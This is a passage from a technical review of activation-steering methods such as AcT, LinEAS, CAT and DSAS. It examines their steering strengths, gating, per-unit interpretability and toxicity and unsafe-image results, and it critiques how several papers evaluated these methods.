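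Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested CAT on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, which predicts an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text. They edited the second half of both the text and the image components. They trained on 90% of the pairs, which left 230 unsafe prompts for testing, and checked the resulting images with ShieldGemma 2, a safety classifier. The CLIPScore, computed on harmless COCO captions, measures how much the edit damages ordinary images. The table gives the settings they selected for each method.

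| Model and map | Gate | Unsafe images | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, unsteered | | 33.9% | 0.35 |
| Difference of means | box | 9.6% | 0.34 |
| Linear-AcT | box | 2.6% | 0.22 |
| Trained affine map | two-class | 8.7% | 0.25 |
| CAT without regularizer | none | 9.1% | 0.34 |
| CAT with regularizer | none | 7.0% | 0.33 |
| Infinity, unsteered | | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | none | 12.2% | 0.32 |
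| Linear-AcT | ellipsoid | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| Trained affine map | two-class | 3.5% | 0.10 |
| CAT without regularizer | ellipsoid | 11.3% | 0.25 |
| CAT with regularizer | box | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Linear-AcT left the fewest unsafe images but badly damaged harmless ones. In one example, it turned a scene containing a gunshot wound into an unrelated portrait resembling an identification photo. Such a picture counts as a success under the classifier. The CLIPScore covers only harmless prompts, so neither measure shows whether a steered unsafe prompt still produces the rest of the scene.

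On Z-Image, regularized CAT left 16 unsafe images out of 230 and the difference of means left 22, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On Infinity, the gap is clearer, with 11 unsafe images for regularized CAT and 28 for the difference of means at the same CLIPScore, but it depends heavily on the regularizer. With the same gate and strength, 4.8% of images were unsafe at r = 0.5, compared with 23.5% at r = 0.25 and 23.9% at r = 0.75. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for regularized CAT and 16 for each other method. They mention no separate validation set, so they probably chose the best settings on the test prompts, and the 4.8% figure is likely too low.

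The gates contributed less than the method's name implies. The selected CAT settings for Z-Image use no gate at all. In the detailed results for Z-Image with the ellipsoid gate, results are identical for every map and strength, with 34.8% of images unsafe, so the gate evidently never opened. The covariance estimate may overfit the training examples, which would make new unsafe prompts look far from the unsafe mean.

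The two models also differed in which components had to be steered. On Z-Image, steering only the text component left 2.2% of images unsafe, while steering only the image component had no effect. On Infinity, steering either component alone left too many images unsafe (30.4% and 33.0%), and only steering both worked. Chrabąszcz and colleagues recommend steering both components in general, but their Z-Image result doesn't support this.

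### Whether the map has to be nonlinear

Chrabąszcz and colleagues argue that linear maps are too simple to separate safe from unsafe content. They first illustrate this with artificial points in two dimensions. In one example, the unsafe points form a horizontal oval and the safe points form a vertical one with the same center. They write that the task requires a rotation, and that Linear-AcT fails because it can only rescale each coordinate. In their plot, Linear-AcT squeezes the points into a thin strip.

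But scaling each coordinate separately is enough, without a rotation. If the unsafe points have standard deviations of 3 and 1 and the safe points 1 and 3, dividing the first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the second by 3 gives the unsafe points the same spread as the safe ones. Linear-AcT should find these slopes, so its failure suggests an error in the implementation. If the image experiments used the same code, this might help explain why Linear-AcT ruined so many pictures in them after keeping most of the content on SDXL. The models, layers and data also differ, so this is only a possibility.

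Another example has four clusters at the corners of a square. The top-right and bottom-left clusters have to move outward, and the other two inward. No per-unit map can do this, but a linear map that mixes the coordinates can. The map

(x, y) → (1.25x + 0.75y, 0.75x + 1.25y)

sends (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (−1, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5), although it also stretches the clusters themselves. Only the remaining example, in which a crescent has to become a round blob, really needs a curved map. It doesn't show that unsafe activations form crescents.

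The trained affine map, T(z) = Wz + b, is a better test because its matrix W can mix units. Without a gate or a regularizer, the nonlinear map did better on Z-Image. At full strength, it left 1.7% of images unsafe with a CLIPScore of 0.33, compared with 6.1% and 0.25 for the affine map. The nonlinear map also did better here than either CAT setting selected for the main table. On Infinity, with the ellipsoid gate at full strength, both maps had a CLIPScore of 0.25. The nonlinear map left 26 unsafe images and the affine map 34, a difference that could be chance.

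Linearity can't be the only reason for the affine map's poor image quality, because a difference of means is also an affine map and it degraded the images far less. For a layer with a thousand units, the matrix W has a million entries, so it can easily overfit about 2,000 training pairs. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also didn't try the affine map with the regularizer, which made the biggest difference to CAT on Infinity. The affine baseline therefore gives some support for using a nonlinear map on Z-Image, but little on Infinity.

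They also repeated the test with sexual content alone, where a single direction might be enough. On Z-Image, the difference of means left 7.3% of images unsafe and CAT left 4.7%, a difference of about one image, since the test had only about 41 prompts. On Infinity, CAT halved the share from 19.5% to 9.8%, but its CLIPScore was only 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the difference of means. These results are weak evidence for their conclusion that even a single category needs a nonlinear map.

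### The age of the tested models

The newest image model tested in these four papers is Z-Image, which came out in November 2025 and is a year old as of December 2026. SDXL came out in 2023, FLUX.1 and DMD2 came out in 2024, and the Infinity paper appeared at a conference in June 2025. The only image model tested with LinEAS in these papers is DMD2, and the only one tested with CHaRS is FLUX.1 [dev]. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't test it on generators that companies offer only as an online service.

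## How transport strength is set

Rodríguez and colleagues present the strength λ as one of AcT's main advantages. With additive methods, users must search for the right multiplier for each model, layer and task, whereas AcT is supposed to work at λ = 1 for all of them. This default has a clear mathematical meaning, but the test evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the published tables.

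### The scale behind λ

The formula T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a) moves every value a fraction λ of the way to its destination. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the distribution of moved values follows McCann's interpolation, the shortest path from source to target in Wasserstein distance. If the map is exact and the source and target are a distance W apart, the distribution at strength λ is λW from the source and |1 − λ|W from the target.

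In the first worked example, the source values are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the target values are 4, 6, 10 and 12, and the map is T(a) = 2a + 2. W for this example is √27.5, or about 5.24.

| λ | Moved values | Distance from source | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0 | 5.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 4, 7, 8.5 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 4, 6, 10, 12 | 5.24 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.5, 8, 13, 15.5 | 7.87 | 2.62 |
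| 2 | 7, 10, 16, 19 | 10.49 | 5.24 |

When λ is above 1, the formula extrapolates past the target. At λ = 2, the values are as far from the target as they were without steering, but on the other side.

The α of ITI-C has no such scale, because the length of its classifier-based vector v isn't set by the distance between the two distributions. Doubling v and halving α gives the same edit. Rodríguez and colleagues extend this criticism to all additive methods, but it doesn't fully apply to CAA, whose vector is the difference of means, so α = 1 moves the source mean exactly onto the target mean.

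The effect of a given strength depends on how many layers are edited, even when the strength has a natural unit. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues ran CAA at strength 1 without tuning the strength. Applied at all layers, it lowered Gemma2-2B's MMLU score from 53.0 to 26.9 and Qwen-7B's from 74.3 to 48.6. Applied only at the middle layer, it didn't reduce toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts in either model. Strength 1 was therefore far too high for all layers and too low for the middle layer alone. AcT fits its maps layer by layer to keep shifts from accumulating in this way.

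### The argument for full strength

The case for λ = 1 rests on four premises:

1. At full strength, the map turns the source distribution into the target distribution.
2. If each unit has the right distribution, the layer as a whole has the right joint distribution.
3. A model whose activations match those on target text will show the target behavior.
4. The target samples represent what the user wants.

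A map reaches the target distribution only if its inputs come from the source distribution. Users also send harmless prompts, and a map that reduces toxicity changes their activations too. In the example above, the map would send the target values 4, 6, 10 and 12 to 10, 14, 22 and 26, far beyond where they should be. Limiting the map to the source range would prevent some of these moves, but the two ranges usually overlap. The straight-line fit and the use of sentence averages also add errors. The match is good on the fitting data, so inputs from outside the source distribution are probably the larger problem. Methods that steer harmless text less do improve the results, as the last part of this section describes.

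Matching each unit separately can leave the correlations between units wrong. Rodríguez and colleagues treat activations as independent to save memory and computation. This may matter little in practice, since Dalili and colleagues found that MiMiC, which matches the full covariance, had no consistent advantage over Linear-AcT. They didn't test whether matching correlations changes the best strength.

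The evidence is mixed on whether matching activations produces the behavior. With Linear-AcT, the share of Gemma2-2B's texts that contained the intended concept peaked near λ = 1. At higher strengths it fell and perplexity rose quickly, as expected from the argument. But Mean-AcT peaked near 2.5 in the same test. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that a pure shift is a poorer approximation of optimal transport, but that doesn't explain why overshooting helps. At λ = 2.5, the shift moves the source mean past the target mean by 1.5 times the original gap, at least at the first edited layer. The activations end up farther from the target than without steering, yet the concept appears more often than at λ = 1.

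Toxicity can also keep falling beyond a strength of 1. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov added a difference of means at one layer. At a strength of 3, the average toxicity score of the continuations fell from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite-3.1-2B, while median perplexity rose by about a third. This may be partly because an edit at a single layer has to be larger to have the same effect as edits at several layers. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which a larger push along a useful direction has a larger effect until the text breaks down. The best strength would then be a compromise between the effect and the damage to the text, and 1 would have no special role.

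The target samples may also differ from what the user wants. Someone who wanted a story about flowers, for example, would prefer the flower maps at half strength, since the text at full strength reads like a botany book. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that the samples limit the map, which depends only on them. For a request such as "slightly like a watercolor", full transport to a set of watercolors is too strong.

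### Where the best strength fell

The table shows the strengths that Rodríguez and colleagues report as best. For truthfulness, it includes only the tests that edited all normalization layers.

| Task | Model and edited layers | Linear-AcT | Mean-AcT | ITI-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | Gemma2-2B, attention | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | Gemma2-2B, normalization | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| | Gemma2-2B, MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
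| | Llama3-8B, attention | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| | Llama3-8B, MLP | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Adding a concept | Gemma2-2B | about 1 | about 2.5 | about 5 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma2-2B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | Llama3-8B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Adding a style | SDXL | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | FLUX | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing an object | SDXL | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | FLUX | 1 | 1 | 5 |

ITI-C needs a search to find the right strength. Its best strength varies from 1 to 13 in this table, and Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues later found that 0.5 worked best overall in their own setup. In the truthfulness tests, some strengths between 1 and 15 cut MMLU scores by more than half. The right value can also depend on the concept, since a strength of 10 worked for football but produced garbled text about clouds.

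Linear-AcT looks far more consistent, but some of the values of 1 in its column are weak evidence for the default. For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues reported the strength that worked best while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. If toxicity keeps falling as λ rises, this rule selects the highest strength that the perplexity limit allows. This may have happened on the MLP layers of Llama3-8B, where Linear-AcT raised perplexity by 0.99 at λ = 0.8. On the attention layers of Gemma2-2B, it raised perplexity by only 0.23 at λ = 1, so the limit was less likely to matter and the result supports the default better.

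For truthfulness, the paper describes the search for the best strength in detail only for ITI-C and ActAdd. It calls λ = 1 AcT's default, so the values of 1 in these rows may be a starting assumption rather than the result of a search. In the image tests, the published series of AcT pictures use strengths from 0 to 1. The guide to the LinEAS code also has users generate text at strengths between 0 and 1. If the best strength is the highest one tested, the results can't show that higher strengths would be worse.

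Later results with LinEAS are mixed. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Alex Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues searched for the least toxic setting that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3%. For Gemma 2 2B, the search gave the same result as their separate test at λ = 1. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the selected setting left 9.8% of continuations toxic, compared with 12.4% at λ = 1, and had higher perplexity, so its strength was almost certainly above 1.

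Jin and colleagues searched strengths from 0.2 to 4 for each AxBench concept, so a failure to tune λ doesn't explain Linear-AcT's low scores. The search included the default, λ = 1, so using it for every concept would probably not have raised the scores. They don't report which strengths scored best, though that would have been a useful test of the default on hundreds of concepts.

For Linear-AcT, 1 is a sensible first value to try. A developer should still test a few values on both sides of it.

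### The range in which a map applies

Strength also depends on which activations the map moves. To remove a behavior, Rodríguez and colleagues move a unit's activation only when it lies between the smallest and largest source values in the fitting data, a range they call the transport support. To add a behavior, they move every activation.

The limit is needed because a few hundred samples give little information about the tails of a distribution, so a fitted line may be badly wrong there. The risk is greatest when the source is narrower than the target, which Rodríguez and colleagues consider typical when removing a behavior. The slope is then above 1, and the move grows with the activation. The map 2a + 2 raises a value of 5 by 7, but it would raise a value of 20 by 22. With a slope below 1, the line pulls extreme values inward instead.

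When limited to the range 1 to 5, this map sends 5 to 12 but leaves 5.1 unchanged. This changes the order of the values, so the limited map isn't an optimal transport map, even if the line inside the range is exact.

To test the choice of range, Rodríguez and colleagues reduced toxicity in Gemma2-2B with nine different ranges. The narrowest ran from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the source values. Wider ones included the 10th to 90th percentiles, the 1st to 99th percentiles, the full observed range, and the whole number line. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range gave the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by less than 1. The whole line raised perplexity further. The test used only one model and one task, and the choice of best range depended on the perplexity limit.

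Narrowing the range also weakens the edit. The narrowest range covers only a fifth of the source values, so most activations don't change even at λ = 1. Some activations, though fewer, also stay unchanged at the default range because AcT computes the range from averages over tokens but applies it to single tokens.

How many tokens this leaves out depends on how much the tokens of a sentence resemble each other. Let ρ be the share of a unit's variance that comes from differences between sentences, with the rest coming from differences within them. For sentences of n tokens, the standard deviation of the averages is

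√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times that of single tokens. With normally distributed activations, the largest of 500 averages typically lies about 3 standard deviations above their mean, and the largest of 32 about 2. The table gives the share of source tokens that would fall outside the range if every sentence had 20 tokens.

| Variance between sentences, ρ | Range from 500 sentences | Range from 32 sentences |
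|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 13% |

These are illustrations, since no one has published ρ for the edited units. But the cluster centers that Makarov computed from text averages are close together, which suggests that real averages vary much less than tokens do.

The tokens outside the range may also matter most, such as those representing an object that fills a small part of an image. If a unit has an activation of 30 on an insult and 0 on the other nineteen tokens, its average over the sentence is only 1.5, so the map may leave the activation on the insult unchanged and shift those on the harmless tokens around it. AcT still reduces toxicity considerably, so shifting the surrounding tokens' activations must often be enough.

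The range also makes the table of best strengths harder to interpret. At λ = 1, AcT applies full transport to every token when it adds a concept, but only to some tokens, and none to the rest, when it removes toxicity. Because these are different edits, the finding that λ = 1 is best for both supports the theory less than it appears to.

### Adjusting the strength for each token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) sets a separate steering strength for each token instead of using one strength for all inputs. It works with any existing steering method. Besides the usual source and target sets, it needs a control set of neutral text that steering should not affect.

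At each edited layer, DSAS trains a logistic classifier to tell source texts from control texts, using each text's average activation vector. Before training, it reduces the vectors to their five main directions of variation, which speeds up the fit and limits overfitting. When the model runs, the classifier gives each token's activation vector t a gate value

h(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·t + b))),

where θ and b are the fitted weights and intercept. The value is near 1 if the token looks like source text and near 0 if it looks like control text. DSAS then replaces t with

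(1 − h(t))t + h(t)T(t, λ).

For a transport map, this is the same as using a strength of h(t)λ. If λ is 2, a token with θ·t + b = 2 gets a strength of 1.76, and one with θ·t + b = −2 gets 0.24. The gate also gives a weaker push to a token that edits at earlier layers have already moved away from the source.

Some layers may not distinguish source from control text. DSAS can skip layers whose classifier has low accuracy in cross-validation, or multiply the gate by 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy. This factor halves the gate at 75% accuracy and reduces it to zero at chance level. The gates add little computation, slowing text generation with Qwen 2.5 7B by about 2 to 6% relative to CAA alone.

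In the toxicity tests, each set had 32 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and the edits applied to the outputs of attention layers. The table shows the share of toxic continuations on the TET prompts. Each method's strength was chosen under the perplexity and MMLU limits described above. CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer are earlier methods that also adapt to the input.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
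|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| LinEAS and gates trained together (ReLU) | 5.2% | 1.6% | 12.9% |
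| LinEAS and gates trained together (sigmoid) | 6.1% | 0.9% | 14.8% |

Adding DSAS to a method lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons. This is good evidence that a uniform strength wastes part of the edit on text that doesn't need it. Some of the gain comes from a stronger edit within the limits. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, LinEAS had a Wikipedia perplexity of 15.5 with DSAS and 14.8 without it. The benefit is clearer when toxicity is similar. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, LinEAS at λ = 1 and LinEAS with DSAS at λ = 2 both left about 12.4% of continuations toxic, but the MMLU score was 60.6 with DSAS and 59.7 without it.

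The last two rows come from training the gates and the LinEAS maps together. The loss adds up two parts over all layers:

Σ Δ + γ Σ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖c′ᵢ − cᵢ‖².

Δ is the LinEAS distance between steered source text and target text. The vectors cᵢ and c′ᵢ are the average activations of control text i without and with steering, and γ sets the weight of this second part. Without the second part, the gates drift towards 1 for every token, which reduces the method to plain LinEAS. The ReLU version replaces the sigmoid in the gate formula with max(0, θ·t + b), which has no upper limit. Neither version is consistently better than adding the gates afterwards.

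DSAS works best with λ above 1, which appears to contradict the theory behind LinEAS. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to learning the map from sentence averages but applying it to single tokens. They used the gates to pick out clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic tokens in the training data. In Gemma 2 2B, the means of these two groups were 2.84 times as far apart as the means of the toxic and non-toxic sentence averages. They conclude that 2.84 is the right strength for applying a map learned from averages to single tokens.

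This figure is probably too high. Picking tokens by their gate values guarantees a gap between the groups, even if the values are mostly noise. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve unrelated to toxicity, the top and bottom quarters would still differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. A simpler reason for a high λ is that the gate is also below 1, so it weakens every push, and a larger λ makes up for this.

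A test with bananas in place of toxic content shows that a uniform strength of 1 can fail badly. The source set had 32 sentences about bananas, and the target set had 32 refusals to discuss them. In the published examples at λ = 1, CAA and ITI still continued a prompt about a monkey with "bananas". They also turned a fairy tale about an old man in a forest into text about programming. With DSAS at λ = 2, the story was still a fairy tale, and the text about the monkey no longer mentioned bananas. But the monkey text was partly nonsense and lacked the intended refusal.

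DSAS also worked on images from DMD2. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used CAA to blur pictures of six kinds of object, including castles and elephants. CAA blurred all pictures equally without gates, but with gates it mostly blurred pictures that contained the object. The blur usually covered the whole picture, not just the object.

The gates determine how λ varies between tokens, but the user still has to choose λ itself. In the toxicity tests, the search for λ covered values from 0 to 10.

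## What can be read from the maps

Researchers who call a steering method interpretable may be making any of three claims:

- The strength has a known meaning. In AcT, λ is the fraction of the way that each activation moves towards its mapped value.
- Each unit has its own scale and shift, which anyone can inspect.
- The units that a sparse map edits show where the model represents a concept.

When Rodríguez and colleagues call AcT interpretable, they mean that its strength is interpretable. This is true of the strength's effect on activations, but not always of its effect on behavior. In the weekday experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, equal steps along a straight path made the model's answer jump between non-consecutive days. Knowing the strength also doesn't help us understand any particular unit or layer.

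### The scale and shift of a unit

If Linear-AcT's slope is above 1, the unit's values are more spread out on target text than on source text. A slope below 1 can mean that the target values are less spread out or that the two distributions have different shapes, because the slope is ω = r × σ_b/σ_a, where r is the correlation between the sorted lists.

The intercept β is easy to misread because it isn't the change in the unit's average. That change is

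m_b − m_a = β + (ω − 1)m_a.

Three made-up units show the difference:

| Source mean | Target mean | ω | β | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

A stored map contains ω and β but not the source mean, so β alone can't show whether the average rises or falls. Judging the size of the change also requires knowing the unit's spread, since a change of 2 is large when the standard deviation is 0.5 and negligible when it is 50.

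AcT fits its maps sequentially and LinEAS trains them jointly, so in both methods a unit's parameters also depend on the maps at other layers. The parameters therefore don't simply describe how the unsteered model's activations differ between source and target text.

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues plot the parameters of one trained LinEAS map. Nearly all scales are between about 0.6 and 1.4, and nearly all shifts are within about 0.4 of zero. The edits are smallest in the middle layers. The caption names Gemma2-2B, but the plot shows 28 layers and that model has 26, so the map probably belongs to one of the Qwen models.

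### Plots of the moved activations

To plot toxic activations before and after the move, Rodríguez and colleagues picked five units per method, each with the highest "normalized cost" in its layer:

c̄ = [(1/n) Σ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)²] / (|m_b − m_a| + σ_a + σ_b).

They write that they chose units this way to show cases where the source and target differ. But the numerator measures the error that remains after the move, so it can be zero even when the two distributions are far apart. If a unit's target values were its source values plus 10, for example, the map would fit perfectly and c̄ would be zero.

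The formula also gives a higher c̄ to units with large activations. Doubling all of a unit's values quadruples the numerator but only doubles the denominator, so c̄ doubles even though the fit is equally good.

If the code follows the formula, the plots show some of the worst fits, so the good overlap under Linear-AcT is encouraging. With ITI-C at a strength of 8, some units barely move and others move much too far, which shows why one multiplier can't suit every unit. But five extreme units per method aren't a representative sample of the nearly 120,000 that AcT edits. The plots also don't show what a unit represents, or whether the model's output depends on it.

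### Why the choice of axes matters

Per-unit maps change when the axes are rotated. In the earlier example, two units each had the same values on source and target text, but their correlation changed from 0.8 to −0.8. The table shows maps fitted to the two units, then to their sum and difference. Apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the slopes, taking the sum and difference rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

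| Quantity | Source values | Target values | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1 |
| a₂ | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1 |
| a₁ + a₂ | −6, 0, 0, 6 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | 1/3 |
| a₁ − a₂ | −2, 0, 0, 2 | −6, 0, 0, 6 | 3 |

Someone who inspects the original units would conclude that neither is related to the behavior. But in the rotated axes, one quantity falls to a third of its value and the other triples.

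A difference of means is the same vector in any axes, but the axes determine how many coordinates it changes and therefore whether the edit counts as sparse. For example, the shift (3, 3) changes both units in the original axes but only the sum in the rotated axes.

Interpreting single units makes sense only if they are meaningful axes. The hidden units inside an MLP layer are good candidates, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The outputs of normalization layers, where AcT and LinEAS often work best, are weaker candidates. The model multiplies each of these units by its own weight, but later layers mostly compute weighted sums of many units.

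Another obstacle is superposition, which *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) describes as a model representing more features than it has dimensions. Some features then share units, so a shift in one unit may affect several features. The paper's steering method instead uses the features of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be easier to interpret.

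Features that are easier to interpret aren't necessarily better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked 90 sparse autoencoders by how interpretable their features were and by how much they improved steering. The rank correlation was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.07, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

### The layers that LinEAS selects

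LinEAS can use a penalty to leave most units unedited. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues trained such sparse maps on Gemma2-2B for the five concepts from their test of combined maps. They then calculated what share of the edited units was in each layer and averaged the shares over the five concepts.

Among the normalization layers that follow the MLP layers, the edits were concentrated in layers 14 to 16 (counting from 0) when the penalty favored dropping single units, and in layers 5, 8 and 9 when it favored dropping whole layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues conclude that some layers are crucial regardless of the concept.

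The agreement between concepts is interesting, but "crucial" is too strong. Changing the penalty changed which layers were selected, even though the model and concepts stayed the same, so at least one selection must reflect the penalty as well as the concepts. All five maps also started from the same 50 generic sentences, so they may share edits that have more to do with those sentences than with any concept.

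The scale of the activations also affects which units the penalty drops. Suppose two units in different layers each need a shift of one standard deviation, which is 0.1 for the first unit and 1 for the second. If each unit's loss is (β − gap)² + 0.2|β|, where β is the shift applied and gap is the shift needed, the best shifts are 0 and 0.9. The penalty drops the first unit, although the source and target differ by the same number of standard deviations in both units.

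An early edit can also make later ones unnecessary, because it changes the activations in later layers. LinEAS may therefore select a layer because it is an efficient place to intervene, even if the model represents the concept just as clearly in other layers.

### Similar words and similar maps

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also tested whether words with similar meanings have similar maps. They drew 83 pairs, containing 94 distinct words, from MEN, a dataset of 3,000 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. They trained a LinEAS map on Gemma2-2B for each word. For each pair, they measured how similar the two shift vectors were and how similar the two scale vectors were, then correlated each measure with the human ratings.

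The paper describes the correlation as strong and reports that sparsity improved it. For shifts, the correlation was highest with a penalty weight of 0.001 on single parameters and 0.0001 on whole layers. For scales, the best weights were 0.0001 on single parameters and 0 on whole layers.

With only 83 pairs, such comparisons are imprecise. A correlation of 0.6, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.72. Picking the best of several penalty settings also tends to exaggerate the benefit of sparsity.

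The result shows that the maps contain information about meaning, which is unsurprising, since sentences about similar things tend to share words. It doesn't show that individual units are meaningful. If the maps were pure shifts compared by cosine similarity, rotating the axes would leave every similarity unchanged, so the correlation would be just as high in axes where no single coordinate meant anything. The benefit of sparsity does depend on the axes, so it is better evidence that individual units matter, but sparsity might also help by removing noise.

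Cosine similarity also depends on the scale of each coordinate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2023) points out that comparing directions requires an inner product, and it isn't clear which one is appropriate for a model's representations. For example, the shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If the first unit's values were ten times larger and the next layer's weights on it ten times smaller, the model would behave the same, but the cosine would be 0.98.

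### Units that detect a concept

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), another group at Apple, studied whether the units that steering methods pick out are interpretable. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, they looked for "expert" units, whose activations separate sentences about a concept from other sentences. Their search method comes from earlier work on steering and doesn't involve a transport map.

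For each concept, they used 400 sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't. They scored each unit by its average precision as a classifier of these sentences, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.29 for a unit no better than chance. A unit counted as an expert if its score was above a threshold. The similarity of two concepts was the number of experts they shared, divided by the number of units that were experts for at least one.

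On 1,000 word pairs from MEN, with a threshold of 0.5, this measure had the following correlations with human ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Experts in Pythia 70M | 0.70 |
| Experts in Pythia 1B | 0.77 |
| Experts in Pythia 12B | 0.79 |
| Best result with single-word embeddings | 0.25 |
| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

Pythia is a family of open language models. The embeddings are a weak baseline because each comes from a single word without context. The search for experts, in comparison, uses hundreds of sentences. But the published version, *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), reports that experts also match human ratings better than sentence embeddings and sparse autoencoder features do.

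Many of the experts shared by members of a category are also experts for the category itself. In Pythia 12B, 42% of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with 0.6% and 8% in two baselines. Across ten categories, the figure ranged from 32% to 76%. In a pilot study, repeating the search with different sentences found largely the same experts, with an overlap of about 0.8.

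This is good evidence that the pattern of experts carries information about meaning, but individual experts may not have a clear meaning. Suppose each concept is a direction, and a unit becomes an expert roughly when that direction points towards the positive side of the unit's axis. Two directions 60 degrees apart fall on the same side of a random axis two thirds of the time, and two at right angles do so half the time. Similar concepts would therefore share more experts even if the axes were random. Repeating the search after a random rotation would show how much the original units matter.

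### What a successful edit shows about location

A successful edit shows that the edited activations can influence the behavior. It doesn't show that the model represents the concept only in those activations, or that every edited unit contributes.

Reducing toxicity by editing a layer does not show that the model represents toxicity there. If a value passes unchanged through three layers, lowering it at any of them has the same effect on the output. Something similar may have happened in the AcT experiment, where editing attention, normalization or MLP layers reduced toxicity in Gemma2-2B.

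A map can also edit units that have no effect on the output. Suppose two units both have higher activations on toxic text, but later layers use only one of them. AcT lowers both, and the text becomes less toxic. The two shifts look equally important in the map, although only one changed the output.

Sparse maps only reduce this problem. LinEAS reduced toxicity in Qwen-7B by editing about 1% of the units, but other units may also represent toxicity, and editing a different 1% might work just as well.

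The LinEAS preprint omits two tests that would help settle this. One would train a map on an equal number of randomly chosen units in the same layers. The other would exclude the selected units and train a new map on the rest.

An exploratory LessWrong post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, does include random controls. Its author directly edited the hidden units of MLP layers in Gemma-2-2B and found small sets of units with large effects that the random controls didn't reproduce. But the project took only about 20 hours and didn't use transport maps, and the author is unsure how far the result generalizes. For LinEAS, the test with random units is the more urgent one, because if random units worked equally well, the selected ones would be little evidence of where the model represents toxicity.
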